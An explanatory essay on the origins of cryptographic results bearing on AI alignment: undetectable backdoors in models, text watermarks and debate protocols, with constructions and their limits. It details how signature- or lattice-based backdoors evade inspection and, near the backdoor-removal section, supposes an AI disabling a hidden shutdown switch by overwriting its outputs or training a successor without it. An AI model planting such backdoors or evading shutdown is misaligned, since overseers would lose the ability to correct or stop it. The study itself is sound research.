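# Why cryptography and complexity results relevant to AI alignment arose outside the safety community

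## What are the results, and who counts as the safety community?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in untested situations. Most research on it is experimental: people train a model, probe it and measure what it does. Since about 2020 there has also been a smaller body of relevant mathematical work, much of it by cryptographers and complexity theorists who did not work on AI safety. Some proved that a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in a model that no feasible inspection will find. Others showed how to mark machine-written text so that only the holder of a key can recognise it, or how a weak checker can catch a much stronger machine giving false answers.

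Alignment researchers now cite, fund and extend this work. The reason so much of it started elsewhere depends on how researchers choose their problems, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to pay theorists to work on alignment. But the assumption that the work did start elsewhere also needs checking.

### What theorists do

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what machines can compute, learn, hide or verify, and what resources they need to do it. Its researchers, or theorists, define a goal precisely, then try to prove that some procedure meets the definition or that none can. They mostly don't build systems. The resource they study is usually running time, and they call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. On an input of length 200, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs 8 million steps,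 while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs more than $10^{60}$.

Most theorems in cryptography depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely trusted statement that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that no such way exists, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field. To argue that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden trigger in a model, a theorist shows how to convert instances of a hard problem into models, so that an algorithm that found the trigger would also solve the hard problem. If the hardness assumption is true, no such algorithm exists.

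This trust can be misplaced. For decades theorists assumed that deciding whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero takes roughly $n^2$ steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points in a network takes roughly $n^3$. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude. These tiny reductions refute both assumptions. The main theorems about hidden triggers don't depend on either one. They rely largely on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that researchers studied the hardness of these problems at length while setting standards for encryption meant to withstand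 quantum computers. That scrutiny is good evidence that the problems are hard, but it doesn't prove it.

Much of what follows also relies on computational indistinguishability. Two things are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. For example, suppose machine A flips a fair coin 1,000 times and prints the results, while machine B flips its coin only 200 times and stretches those 200 bits to 1,000 using a fixed, public recipe called a pseudorandom generator. The two are statistically very different, since A can print any of $2^{1000}$ strings and B at most $2^{200}$ of them. An observer with unlimited time could check whether the recipe can produce a printed string by running it on every possible 200-bit input. But that would take about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ runs, and if the generator is good, the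 two machines are computationally indistinguishable.

Formally, let $n$ be the number of real coin flips in machine B, and let $D$ be any efficient algorithm that reads a printout and answers 1 or 0. The machines are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such $D$, the gap

$$\left|\Pr[D(A_n)=1]-\Pr[D(B_n)=1]\right|$$

eventually drops below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ as $n$ grows. Now put an honestly trained model in place of A and a tampered one in place of B, or ordinary chatbot text and watermarked text. The definition carries over unchanged.

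### Three families of results

Theorists group the results in much the same way. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, has lectures on watermarking, verification and backdoors, in that order, followed by two on alignment.

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that backdoors can escape any efficient inspector with black-box access, who can only query the model. For some simple networks, it proved this even for white-box access, where the inspector also reads the weights and code. Alignment researchers worry about models that behave well in every test and badly once some condition arises after release. A backdoored model is a clean mathematical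 example, though the match is imperfect because the theorems concern a human attacker who plants the trigger on purpose. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that a backdoor cannot be hidden in this way if the attacker works only through the labels of poisoned training data. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples can learn it too.

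A watermark is a statistical signal in a model's output that the holder of a key can detect. Watermarks for text are older than chatbots, but the early schemes, as *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) recounts, embedded the signal in a fixed document. A language model draws each successive word or word-fragment at random from a list of probabilities, so the signal can be hidden in the random draws. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), wanted a watermark to be undetectable (without the key, marked and unmarked text are computationally indistinguishable), sound (the detector almost never flags text written independently of the key) and robust (the signal survives editing). Watermarking's relevance to alignment is less obvious. The theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, reports that colleagues in alignment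 tell him they care more about a superintelligence wiping out humanity than about undergraduates' term papers. He answers that watermarking raises the general question of whether, and in what sense, people can stamp an AI so that its outputs always remain recognisable.

Verification is the oldest family and the one closest to alignment. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover and accepts false claims only with small probability. In a debate, two powerful, untrusted systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Developers train models partly on human judgements, but people can't reliably judge work that is too long or difficult, a problem alignment researchers call scalable oversight. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, uses the example of a model that drafts legal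 contracts, where the goal is a protocol in which a human rater reads a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract gets. Aaronson points out that the classical theorems on interactive proofs require a mathematical statement to check, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will do what I want" as one.

The main works, in order of date:

- 1985: Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduce interactive proofs.
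- 1992: Adi Shamir publishes IP = PSPACE: interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.
- 2018: Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei propose debate as an alignment method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and show that DEBATE = PSPACE.
- April 2022: Goldwasser and colleagues construct undetectable backdoors.
- November 2022: Aaronson gives a public lecture on AI safety that includes his watermark for language models.
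- January 2023: John Kirchenbauer and colleagues publish a watermark that nudges a model towards a shifting list of favoured words.
- November 2023: Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras adapt debate to debaters with limited computing power.
- February 2024: Christ and Gunn build undetectable watermarks that survive random edits.
- September 2024: Christiano and three co-authors, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), compare the difficulty of defending against a backdoor with the difficulty of learning.
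- July 2026: Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors in a class of deep networks that stay hidden even from inspectors with unlimited computing power.
- July 2026: Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replace the two debaters with a single prover for some tasks that rely on human judgement.

### The safety community, and what "outside" means

The safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The clearest example in theory is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave and produced the September 2024 paper on backdoor defence. AI laboratories have safety teams, such as OpenAI's former Superalignment team. Some governments have institutes. The UK AI Security Institute leads The Alignment Project, a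 fund of over £15 million backed by several governments, companies and philanthropists, and the Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). The private funder that recurs is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Much of the community's discussion takes place on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post arguments and results, often without going through a journal or conference. The Alignment Project used it to publish a long list of open problems in complexity theory that it wanted to fund.

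People move in and out of the safety community. Aaronson worked mostly on quantum computing for about 25 years, then spent a two-year leave at OpenAI, and now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a theory and alignment group at the University of Texas at Austin. Whether he counts as an outsider depends on the year, which is one reason to classify papers rather than people. Five features of a paper help to classify it.

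| Feature | Suggests an outside origin | Suggests an inside origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' employer | University, or a company's general research group | ARC, a laboratory's safety team, a government AI safety institute |
| Funder | National science agency, general research foundation, company fellowship | Coefficient Giving, The Alignment Project |
| Venue | Cryptography or theory conference | Alignment Forum, safety workshop |
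| Motive stated in the paper | Fraud, outsourcing, privacy, or a puzzle internal to the field | Oversight or control of advanced AI |
| Literature cited | Cryptography, complexity, learning theory | Earlier alignment papers and posts |

These tests are not equally good. Employment is the easiest to check, but it gives no single answer for a mixed team. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) lists as authors both Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and Ilan Newman, whose 1991 result on random bits in communication the paper cites. Funding is ambiguous because much of it isn't tied to a topic, and one paper can have several sources. The acknowledgments of *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) list an Open Philanthropy award and ordinary Stanford fellowships. The stated motive bears most directly on why somebody took up a problem. But authors write introductions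 last, for readers they hope to persuade, so they may have found the stated motive after proving the theorem.

Citations are probably the weakest evidence. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed how to remove certain backdoors without first detecting them. They worked at Berkeley and MIT, had funding from the US National Science Foundation and a Simons Investigator Award, and used the running example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest supplier. These details look like signs of outside work, but they also compare their model with ARC's in a long paragraph. They describe the ARC paper as contemporaneous, so the citation suggests that they knew of alignment research by the time they wrote the paper, but it is poor evidence that alignment research prompted the project.

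*How to Avoid Debate* counts as inside or outside work depending on the test. It is outside work by employer, since all three authors are at MIT. It is inside work by funder and motive, since the UK institute's Alignment Project funded it and its abstract opens with the problem of verifying that the output of AI models matches our intentions. Its references are mixed, ranging from the interactive proofs of 1985 to a 2025 Alignment Forum post by Irving and Simon Marshall. Chen and colleagues take their research question from that post, in which Irving and Marshall argue that an interactive proof must "relativize" to be useful for AI safety, meaning that it must still work when the computation can consult a black box such as a human judge. Earlier researchers had turned to debate to meet that requirement, and Chen and colleagues asked whether a single prover could meet it. The venue test doesn't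 apply because the paper is a preprint. The paper is probably best understood as using tools from cryptography to answer a question from the safety community, so neither "inside" nor "outside" describes it well.

The premise that these results arose outside the safety community is therefore partly false. Debate began as an alignment proposal, and Aaronson devised his watermark while on leave at OpenAI. Other cases fit the premise much better, so each family of results needs to be tested separately. The 2022 backdoor paper looks like the best recent candidate for a result from outside the community. Its authors worked at Berkeley, MIT and the Institute for Advanced Study, and the danger they described was a bank buying a rigged loan classifier.

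## Why did cryptographers study hidden backdoors in machine learning models?

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote the 2022 paper because they were worried about dishonest contractors. Training a good model takes expertise and a lot of computing power, so many organisations pay someone else to do it. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on examples it had held back. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this "profile-cleaning" service to applicants. The researchers wanted to know whether the bank could ever detect this.

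The paper doesn't mention alignment. Its references cover cryptography, learning theory and a good deal of work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), but include nothing from the alignment literature. The attacker is a company with a commercial motive, and the classifier has no goals of its own.

Or Zamir met his three co-authors while he was at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to the institute's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022). He and Michael Kim were postdoctoral researchers, while Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan were senior cryptographers. Other researchers had been hiding backdoors in models for years, mostly by trial and error. One group would publish a hiding method, another would publish a detector, and the first would try again. Vaikuntanathan told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable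 Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no theory of why.

In the closest earlier work, from 2021, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin built backdoors by hand and wrote that these left no artifacts in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues objected that this meant only that the backdoors evaded existing detectors. No one could prove that a backdoor was undetectable because the term had not been defined.

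### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

The definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest one: it takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that answers 1 or −1, for approve or reject. Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. Activate takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns an altered input $x'$ such that

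$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

The number $\gamma$ limits how far the input may move, so the altered loan application has to look much like the original.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable if $h$ and $\tilde h$ are computationally indistinguishable to an inspector with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if the same holds for white-box access. Either way, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as the one without a backdoor, or measuring its accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

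Non-replicability, a separate property, protects Snoogle's business. The backdoor is non-replicable if collecting many pairs of original and altered applications gives a rival no more than a negligible advantage in producing a new altered application.

The definition of an undetectable backdoor does not require that flipping a model's decision be hard for people without the key, and this omission later caused problems.

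### Why testing fails

The first theorem applies to every training procedure. If one-way functions exist, anyone who trains a model can give it a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography requires that such functions exist, so this is about as weak as assumptions in cryptography get.

The proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anybody with the matching public key can check a signature, but producing a valid one is feasible only with the private key. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature. Ordinary inputs fail the signature check, so the model gives its ordinary answer, but when the signature is valid it gives whatever answer the attacker wants.

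Suppose a random input passes a 128-bit check with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$. If the bank runs a trillion random tests, its chance of triggering the backdoor even once is about $3\times10^{-27}$. Running a trillion tests every second for the age of the universe would raise the chance to only about one in 800 million, so the bank's tests would almost certainly show no sign of the backdoor.

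These numbers don't really depend on signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that responds to a secret pattern in the input, and random tests miss it just as reliably. But anyone who reads the network, or studies enough altered inputs, can learn the pattern and use it. Signatures prevent this because any input on which the honest and backdoored models disagree must contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input by any method would have forged a signature, even if they could read the whole model.

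Someone who inspects the model's internals may well notice that it contains a signature check and conclude that something is wrong. The theorem guarantees only that they can't work out how to trigger the backdoor. The bank would be safe from this construction if it inspected the model and knew what to look for.

### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

In the second set of results, the bank specifies the training algorithm and the data, then inspects every weight afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in this white-box setting for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer.

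The main backdoor uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the final layer. An honest trainer draws the random weights from a Gaussian distribution, which in many dimensions looks like a fuzzy ball. A dishonest trainer uses a distribution that cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes, which looks like the same ball from almost every direction but has stripes when viewed from one secret direction. That direction is the key, and someone who knows it can shift an input so that the classifier's answer flips.

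Telling the ball from the pancakes is at least as hard as some standard problems about finding short vectors in lattices. If those problems are hard even for quantum computers, no efficient inspector can tell the difference. The second construction, for neural networks with a different activation function, relies instead on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

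In both cases the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in the choice of random numbers. So even a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the right training program would not protect the bank unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

To activate the Fourier-feature backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the key is added can subtract the first from the second and recover the key. This makes the white-box backdoor easy to copy, and "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" leaves open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

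### The older cryptography behind it

Almost everything needed to build the backdoors already existed, and Goldwasser had helped develop some of it. According to Quanta Magazine, in 1988 she and two colleagues developed the first digital signature scheme with a fully rigorous security proof. By 1990 Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel had shown that one-way functions are enough to build signatures.

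The idea of sabotage by cryptography is nearly as old. In 1997 Adam Young and Moti Yung gave the name kleptography to the use of cryptographic techniques to plant backdoors inside cryptographic systems. The famous case is Dual_EC, a random-number generator in a US government standard. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 made that suspicion much more serious. Goldwasser and colleagues cite both episodes as background. Dual_EC closely resembles their white-box result, since in each case the saboteur corrupts a source of randomness and everything that depends on it looks normal.

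Lattice problems had also appeared in machine learning research before. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used lattice-based encryption in 2006 to show that some simple-looking functions are hard to learn. Joan Bruna and three colleagues introduced continuous learning with errors, the problem behind the pancakes, in 2021, building on research into tasks that are inherently hard for learning algorithms. Their work may partly explain the timing of the backdoor paper, which followed within about a year. It can't fully explain it, because the ingredients for the signature construction had been available for three decades.

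Other researchers came close to the idea of an undetectable backdoor. In 2020 Sanjam Garg and colleagues put signatures inside classifiers for the opposite purpose, to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples. In 2021 Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon showed how a trainer could use cryptography to pass off a useless model as one that had learned well. A cryptographer who knew this work and had read about machine learning backdoors had good reason to ask whether a backdoor could be provably undetectable, even without considering misaligned AI.

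This doesn't prove that the four had never thought about alignment, but it is consistent with their later presentations. When Goldwasser spoke to an OpenAI audience in 2024, she still used the loan example and talked about trust in the presence of adversaries, according to the summary in OpenAI Forum's *On Trust* (2024). In his 2025 slides, *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan lists undetectable manipulation and alignment as separate challenges and says that alignment still lacks a definition. Backdoors had a definition by then, which is presumably part of their appeal to cryptographers.

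### What is wrong with the white-box result

The white-box theorems were clearly limited from the start, since they cover only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which could erase a pattern hidden in the initial random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, adds that the 2022 proofs compare the tampered weights with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution that untampered weights should follow in an already trained model.

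Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, who also work on watermarks, later noticed a more serious problem, that people without the key can do better than the keyholder. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the lattice-based construction, an efficient attacker who knows nothing about the backdoor can find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor supplies. Aaronson also credits Neekon Vafa with pointing out technical issues in the paper, and says that further work is needed to clarify the situation.

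This objection leaves the undetectability proof intact, but it refutes the claim that the key gives its owner a special power. An outsider's search must also work on honest networks of this kind. If it worked only on backdoored ones, running it would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. Snoogle's rivals could therefore sell profile-cleaning against a classifier that nobody had tampered with.

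Vaikuntanathan now treats this as a flaw in the original goal. In his slides, he adds a requirement he calls "power asymmetry", which means that flipping decisions should be hard without the key. He then says it is an open problem whether white-box undetectable backdoors for classification exist, and thanks Christ and Gunn. Since he co-wrote the 2022 paper, this is strong evidence that the white-box result doesn't achieve what readers took from it. He still presents the signature construction as a working example of a black-box backdoor.

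Several groups have tried to go further:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gets white-box undetectability for a broader class of models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful way of scrambling programs that remains far from practical. As Bogdanov and colleagues note, the honest models must also contain scrambled circuits, so the comparison is with a rather odd kind of honest model.
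- *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tests the signature-based backdoor on image classifiers. It works, but checking signatures adds a heavy computing cost, and it needs the inspector to have only black-box access.
- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the approach behind the second 2022 construction to image classifiers that are already trained.
- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), by Marte Eggen and colleagues, proposes another construction for modern classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence of robustness to defences as empirical.

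In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues gave the strongest proof of power asymmetry. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the keyholder can do with what the best efficient outsider can do. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage, and the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1. The strength of their own backdoor grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$, where the network's first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$.

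But this is a different kind of backdoor, which lets the keyholder take any input and produce a very different one that the network maps to almost the same output. It can fool a system that matches images by similarity, for example, but it doesn't flip a loan decision. The theorem also requires a frozen random first layer and later layers that never squash distinct inputs together. An ordinary classifier, which reduces an image to one of ten labels, would usually violate the second condition.

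Their undetectability guarantee is also weaker than cryptographers normally demand. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage over guessing, but this advantage shrinks slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{m/n}$. In small experiments, the planted solution was hundreds of millions of times better than anything three search algorithms found. The proof of statistical undetectability no longer applies when the planted solution is that strong, though the researchers think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail.

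As of July 2026, Vaikuntanathan's question appears to be open. Choudhary and colleagues may have come closest to answering it for classifiers. The July survey describes their undetectability result and experiments but mentions no proof that outsiders can't match the keyholder. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), from September, still correctly cites the 2022 theorem as proof of white-box undetectability, though that theorem doesn't appear to settle Vaikuntanathan's question.

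### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if inspection can't find a backdoor, the bank might be able to disable it, a possibility Goldwasser and colleagues considered from the beginning. Retraining the model a little doesn't necessarily help. They proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. They had more success with smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. Smoothing works if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, but an attacker who knows how much smoothing to expect can make larger changes.

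Zamir compared a better defence to hand sanitiser, which you can use without knowing whether your hands are dirty. In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues, now including Jonathan Shafer and Vafa, proved theorems about removing backdoors without first detecting them. They used random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s in which a program answers a hard question by answering several random ones.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and gets a random 15% of questions wrong. If you want 37 + 45 but don't trust the program on that question, you can pick a random number, say 80, and ask for 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 45 − 80, which gives 65. You then ask for 17 + 65, which gives 82, the right answer. All three replies are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.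 It wouldn't matter if somebody had rigged the program to fail on 37 + 45, since you would almost never ask that question.

The same trick can work on a model. The attacker chooses the input where the model will misbehave, but the model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs or the bank would reject it. The defender therefore runs the model on several random inputs, each of which looks like ordinary data by itself, and combines the answers to work out the answer at the input that matters. This method can succeed where smoothing fails because smoothing uses only nearby inputs, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all of them.

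It requires the right answers to follow a pattern that connects different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for two settings:

- **Cleaning the whole model.** This works when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few input features.
- **Cleaning one answer at a time.** This is cheaper, and works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs.

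In both settings the defender needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the suspect model that it can't check. The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They may still contain errors, but the attacker no longer controls them. The procedure must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could just train one.

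The assumption about the true labels is strong. Some assumption is unavoidable, because the paper shows that no secure method can work for every distribution of data. But it is far from obvious that loan defaults follow a low-degree polynomial, and nobody would expect conversation to. Vaikuntanathan's answer to whether one can remove a backdoor without detecting it is "(Maybe) YES!" He suggests looking at recent work which found that one can approximate a language model's predictions after one passage by combining its predictions after several unrelated ones. If that structure is reliable enough, it might support a kind of self-reduction for language models, but this is still a research idea.

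Aaronson's motive is explicitly alignment. He imagines developers planting a backdoor as a hidden off-switch. If the AI became dangerous, they would give it a secret phrase and it would shut down. Even the AI, examining its own weights, couldn't find the phrase in any reasonable time. Here removal is the threat, because it would disable the off-switch.

Aaronson objects that an AI might be able to remove a backdoor it can't detect. The AI could wrap itself in code that overwrites any output resembling a response to a shutdown command, or train a second AI with the same goals and no off-switch. It could do either without finding the backdoor, just as the bank could remove Snoogle's without finding it. Aaronson therefore proposes a new problem for theorists: define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up capabilities it would rather keep.

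## Did the watermarking of AI text begin inside or outside a safety team?

Judged by employer, the first watermark designed for a modern chatbot began inside a safety team. Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on the theory of alignment, and he spent most of his first months there on a watermark for text. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and the best-known academic papers on watermarking chatbot text came later.

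But Aaronson's colleagues don't seem to have asked for a watermark. *OpenAI!*, his June 2022 announcement of the move, listed three possible projects: learning in settings where a wrong query can be fatal, explaining a network's outputs, and letting weak agents check stronger ones. Watermarking wasn't on the list, although he mentioned spambots and propaganda as worries. He told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, that he spent that summer looking for something a theorist could contribute to a field without agreed axioms. Trolls who were impersonating people very convincingly on his blog helped give him the idea. A language model would make impersonation much easier, along with spam, propaganda and cheating on term papers. In each case the culprit has to hide that a machine wrote the text, so a reliable way to detect this would hinder most misuses at once.

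Aaronson gave a more practical reason in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. He wanted a project that OpenAI could deploy, that addressed a real safety worry, and that could draw on theoretical computer science, and he had feared that no such project existed. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged him in their weekly calls but kept asking for a mathematical definition of goodness. Watermarking was a problem a theorist could solve, and it addressed the danger of people misusing an AI that does what they ask.

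OpenAI had two obvious alternatives to watermarking. It could store everything its models wrote and look up suspicious passages, but answering such queries might reveal what other customers had been writing. It could also train a second model to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI released a tool of this kind in early 2023, and people found passages of Shakespeare and the Bible that such tools attributed to a machine. Detectors should also become less accurate as language models improve, since a language model's task is to predict what a person would write.

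### How Aaronson's scheme works

Aaronson left the model's probabilities alone and changed how the software around the model draws each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark):

1. For each candidate token, take the run of five tokens that would end with it (the last four tokens of the text, then the candidate).
2. Feed this run into a pseudorandom function with a secret key. The function returns a number $r$ between 0 and 1. It always returns the same number for the same run, but without the key the numbers look random.
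3. If the model gave the candidate probability $p$, compute $r^{1/p}$. Choose the candidate with the largest result.

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" a probability of 0.3, and the function returns an $r$ of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". Then "cat" gets $0.5^{1/0.7}\approx 0.37$ and "dog" gets $0.9^{1/0.3}\approx 0.70$, so the software writes "dog". The exponent shrinks $r$ more for less likely tokens. For a token with probability 0.01, the exponent is 100, so even an $r$ of 0.99 shrinks to 0.37.

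This handicap is exactly the right size. To someone without the key, each $r$ looks like a uniformly random number, so the chance that $r^{1/p}$ is at most $v$ is the chance that $r$ is at most $v^p$, which is $v^p$. Token $i$ wins if every other token's result falls below its own. Adding up over all the values $v$ that its result could take gives

$$\Pr[i \text{ wins}]=\int_0^1 p_i\,v^{p_i-1}\prod_{j\neq i}v^{p_j}\,dv=\int_0^1 p_i\,v^{(p_1+\cdots+p_k)-1}\,dv=p_i.$$

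The last step works because the probabilities sum to 1, which makes the exponent zero. "Dog" still has a 30% chance. Aaronson found that this surprised people, who had assumed a watermark must reduce quality. He calls the method the Gumbel Softmax Scheme, after the Gumbel distribution, which appears when you rewrite the rule using logarithms.

The detector has the text and the key but usually not the prompt, so it can't recover the probabilities. It can recompute $r$ for every token in the text, and it adds up

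$$\sum \ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The "dog" above contributes $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. In text written without the key, the values of $r$ are uniformly random and each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, the values tend to be high because a high $r$ helped each token be chosen. If the model was choosing among $k$ equally likely tokens, the average contribution is $1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1k$, which is 1.5 for two tokens and about 2.1 for four. A marked passage of 200 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options, would therefore have an expected score of 300. Unmarked text of that length averages 200, and would reach 300 less than once in 100 million passages.

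If there is only one possible token, the formula gives 1, the same as for unmarked text. The token wins whatever its $r$ is, so its presence tells the detector nothing. The scheme therefore depends on entropy, which measures how much real choice the model has. Aaronson's example is a request for the first 200 prime numbers, where there is almost nowhere to put a signal. He proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows like

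$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $\delta$ is the average entropy per token and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text required, while cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal.

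### What the academic groups knew, and what they wanted

Aaronson's November lecture described the pseudorandom function and the score, but gave the selection rule only for equally likely options. Two months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) at the University of Maryland published a complete scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. They cite the lecture, note that details aren't available, and hope to compare the two methods when more is known.

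Their method uses the previous token to split the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list, then raises the probabilities of the green tokens. A detector counts the green tokens. In one test on 200-token passages, the method caught 98.4% of marked text at a threshold that should wrongly flag about 3 human passages in 100,000. Unlike Aaronson's method, theirs changes the model's probabilities. With the boost used in that test, if "dog" were green and "cat" red, the chance of "dog" would rise from 30% to 76%.

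Kirchenbauer and colleagues trace their ideas to text watermarks from 2001 and to a 2017 method of hiding messages by splitting a model's vocabulary at random. They knew that Aaronson was working on the problem, which may have encouraged them, but they can't have copied a rule he hadn't published. In spring 2023 Aaronson said on the AXRP podcast that others had independently rediscovered some of his ideas, which he took as a sign that the ideas were natural. He was probably right, and if so, watermarks for chatbots would have arrived at about the same time without any alignment team.

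The academic groups also cite people's misuse of AI as their motive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues list election manipulation, fake news, cheating on essays and coding assignments, and the pollution of future training data with machine-written text. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues at Stanford (2023) focus on provenance, or where a document came from. Their example is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which had banned answers written by ChatGPT but could not reliably enforce the ban.

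Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, open with a student who has a model write her homework. They worry just as much about teachers falsely accusing students, since existing detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often. In slides for a talk on the paper, Christ and colleagues also cite misinformation, mass online campaigns and pressure from the US government.

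This third group had personal links to both earlier lines of work. Or Zamir co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper with three others, and Sam Gunn had been Aaronson's undergraduate student in Texas. The group cites the backdoor paper for using, as they do, a cryptographic notion of indistinguishability in machine learning. They also describe Aaronson's project, citing his blog, with some caution about exactly what it guarantees.

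Researchers kept citing Aaronson's talks as the reference for his scheme. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) cites the slides of his plenary lecture at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference, and *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) cites a talk he gave at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. On AXRP, he also asked for two kinds of watermark that he didn't know how to build: one that anyone could check but only the key's owner could insert, and one hidden in the weights of a model that anybody can download. Cryptographers proposed the first kind within months, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, and Christ, Gunn and others worked on the second in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024). Both papers cite him, although cryptographers might well have asked these questions anyway.

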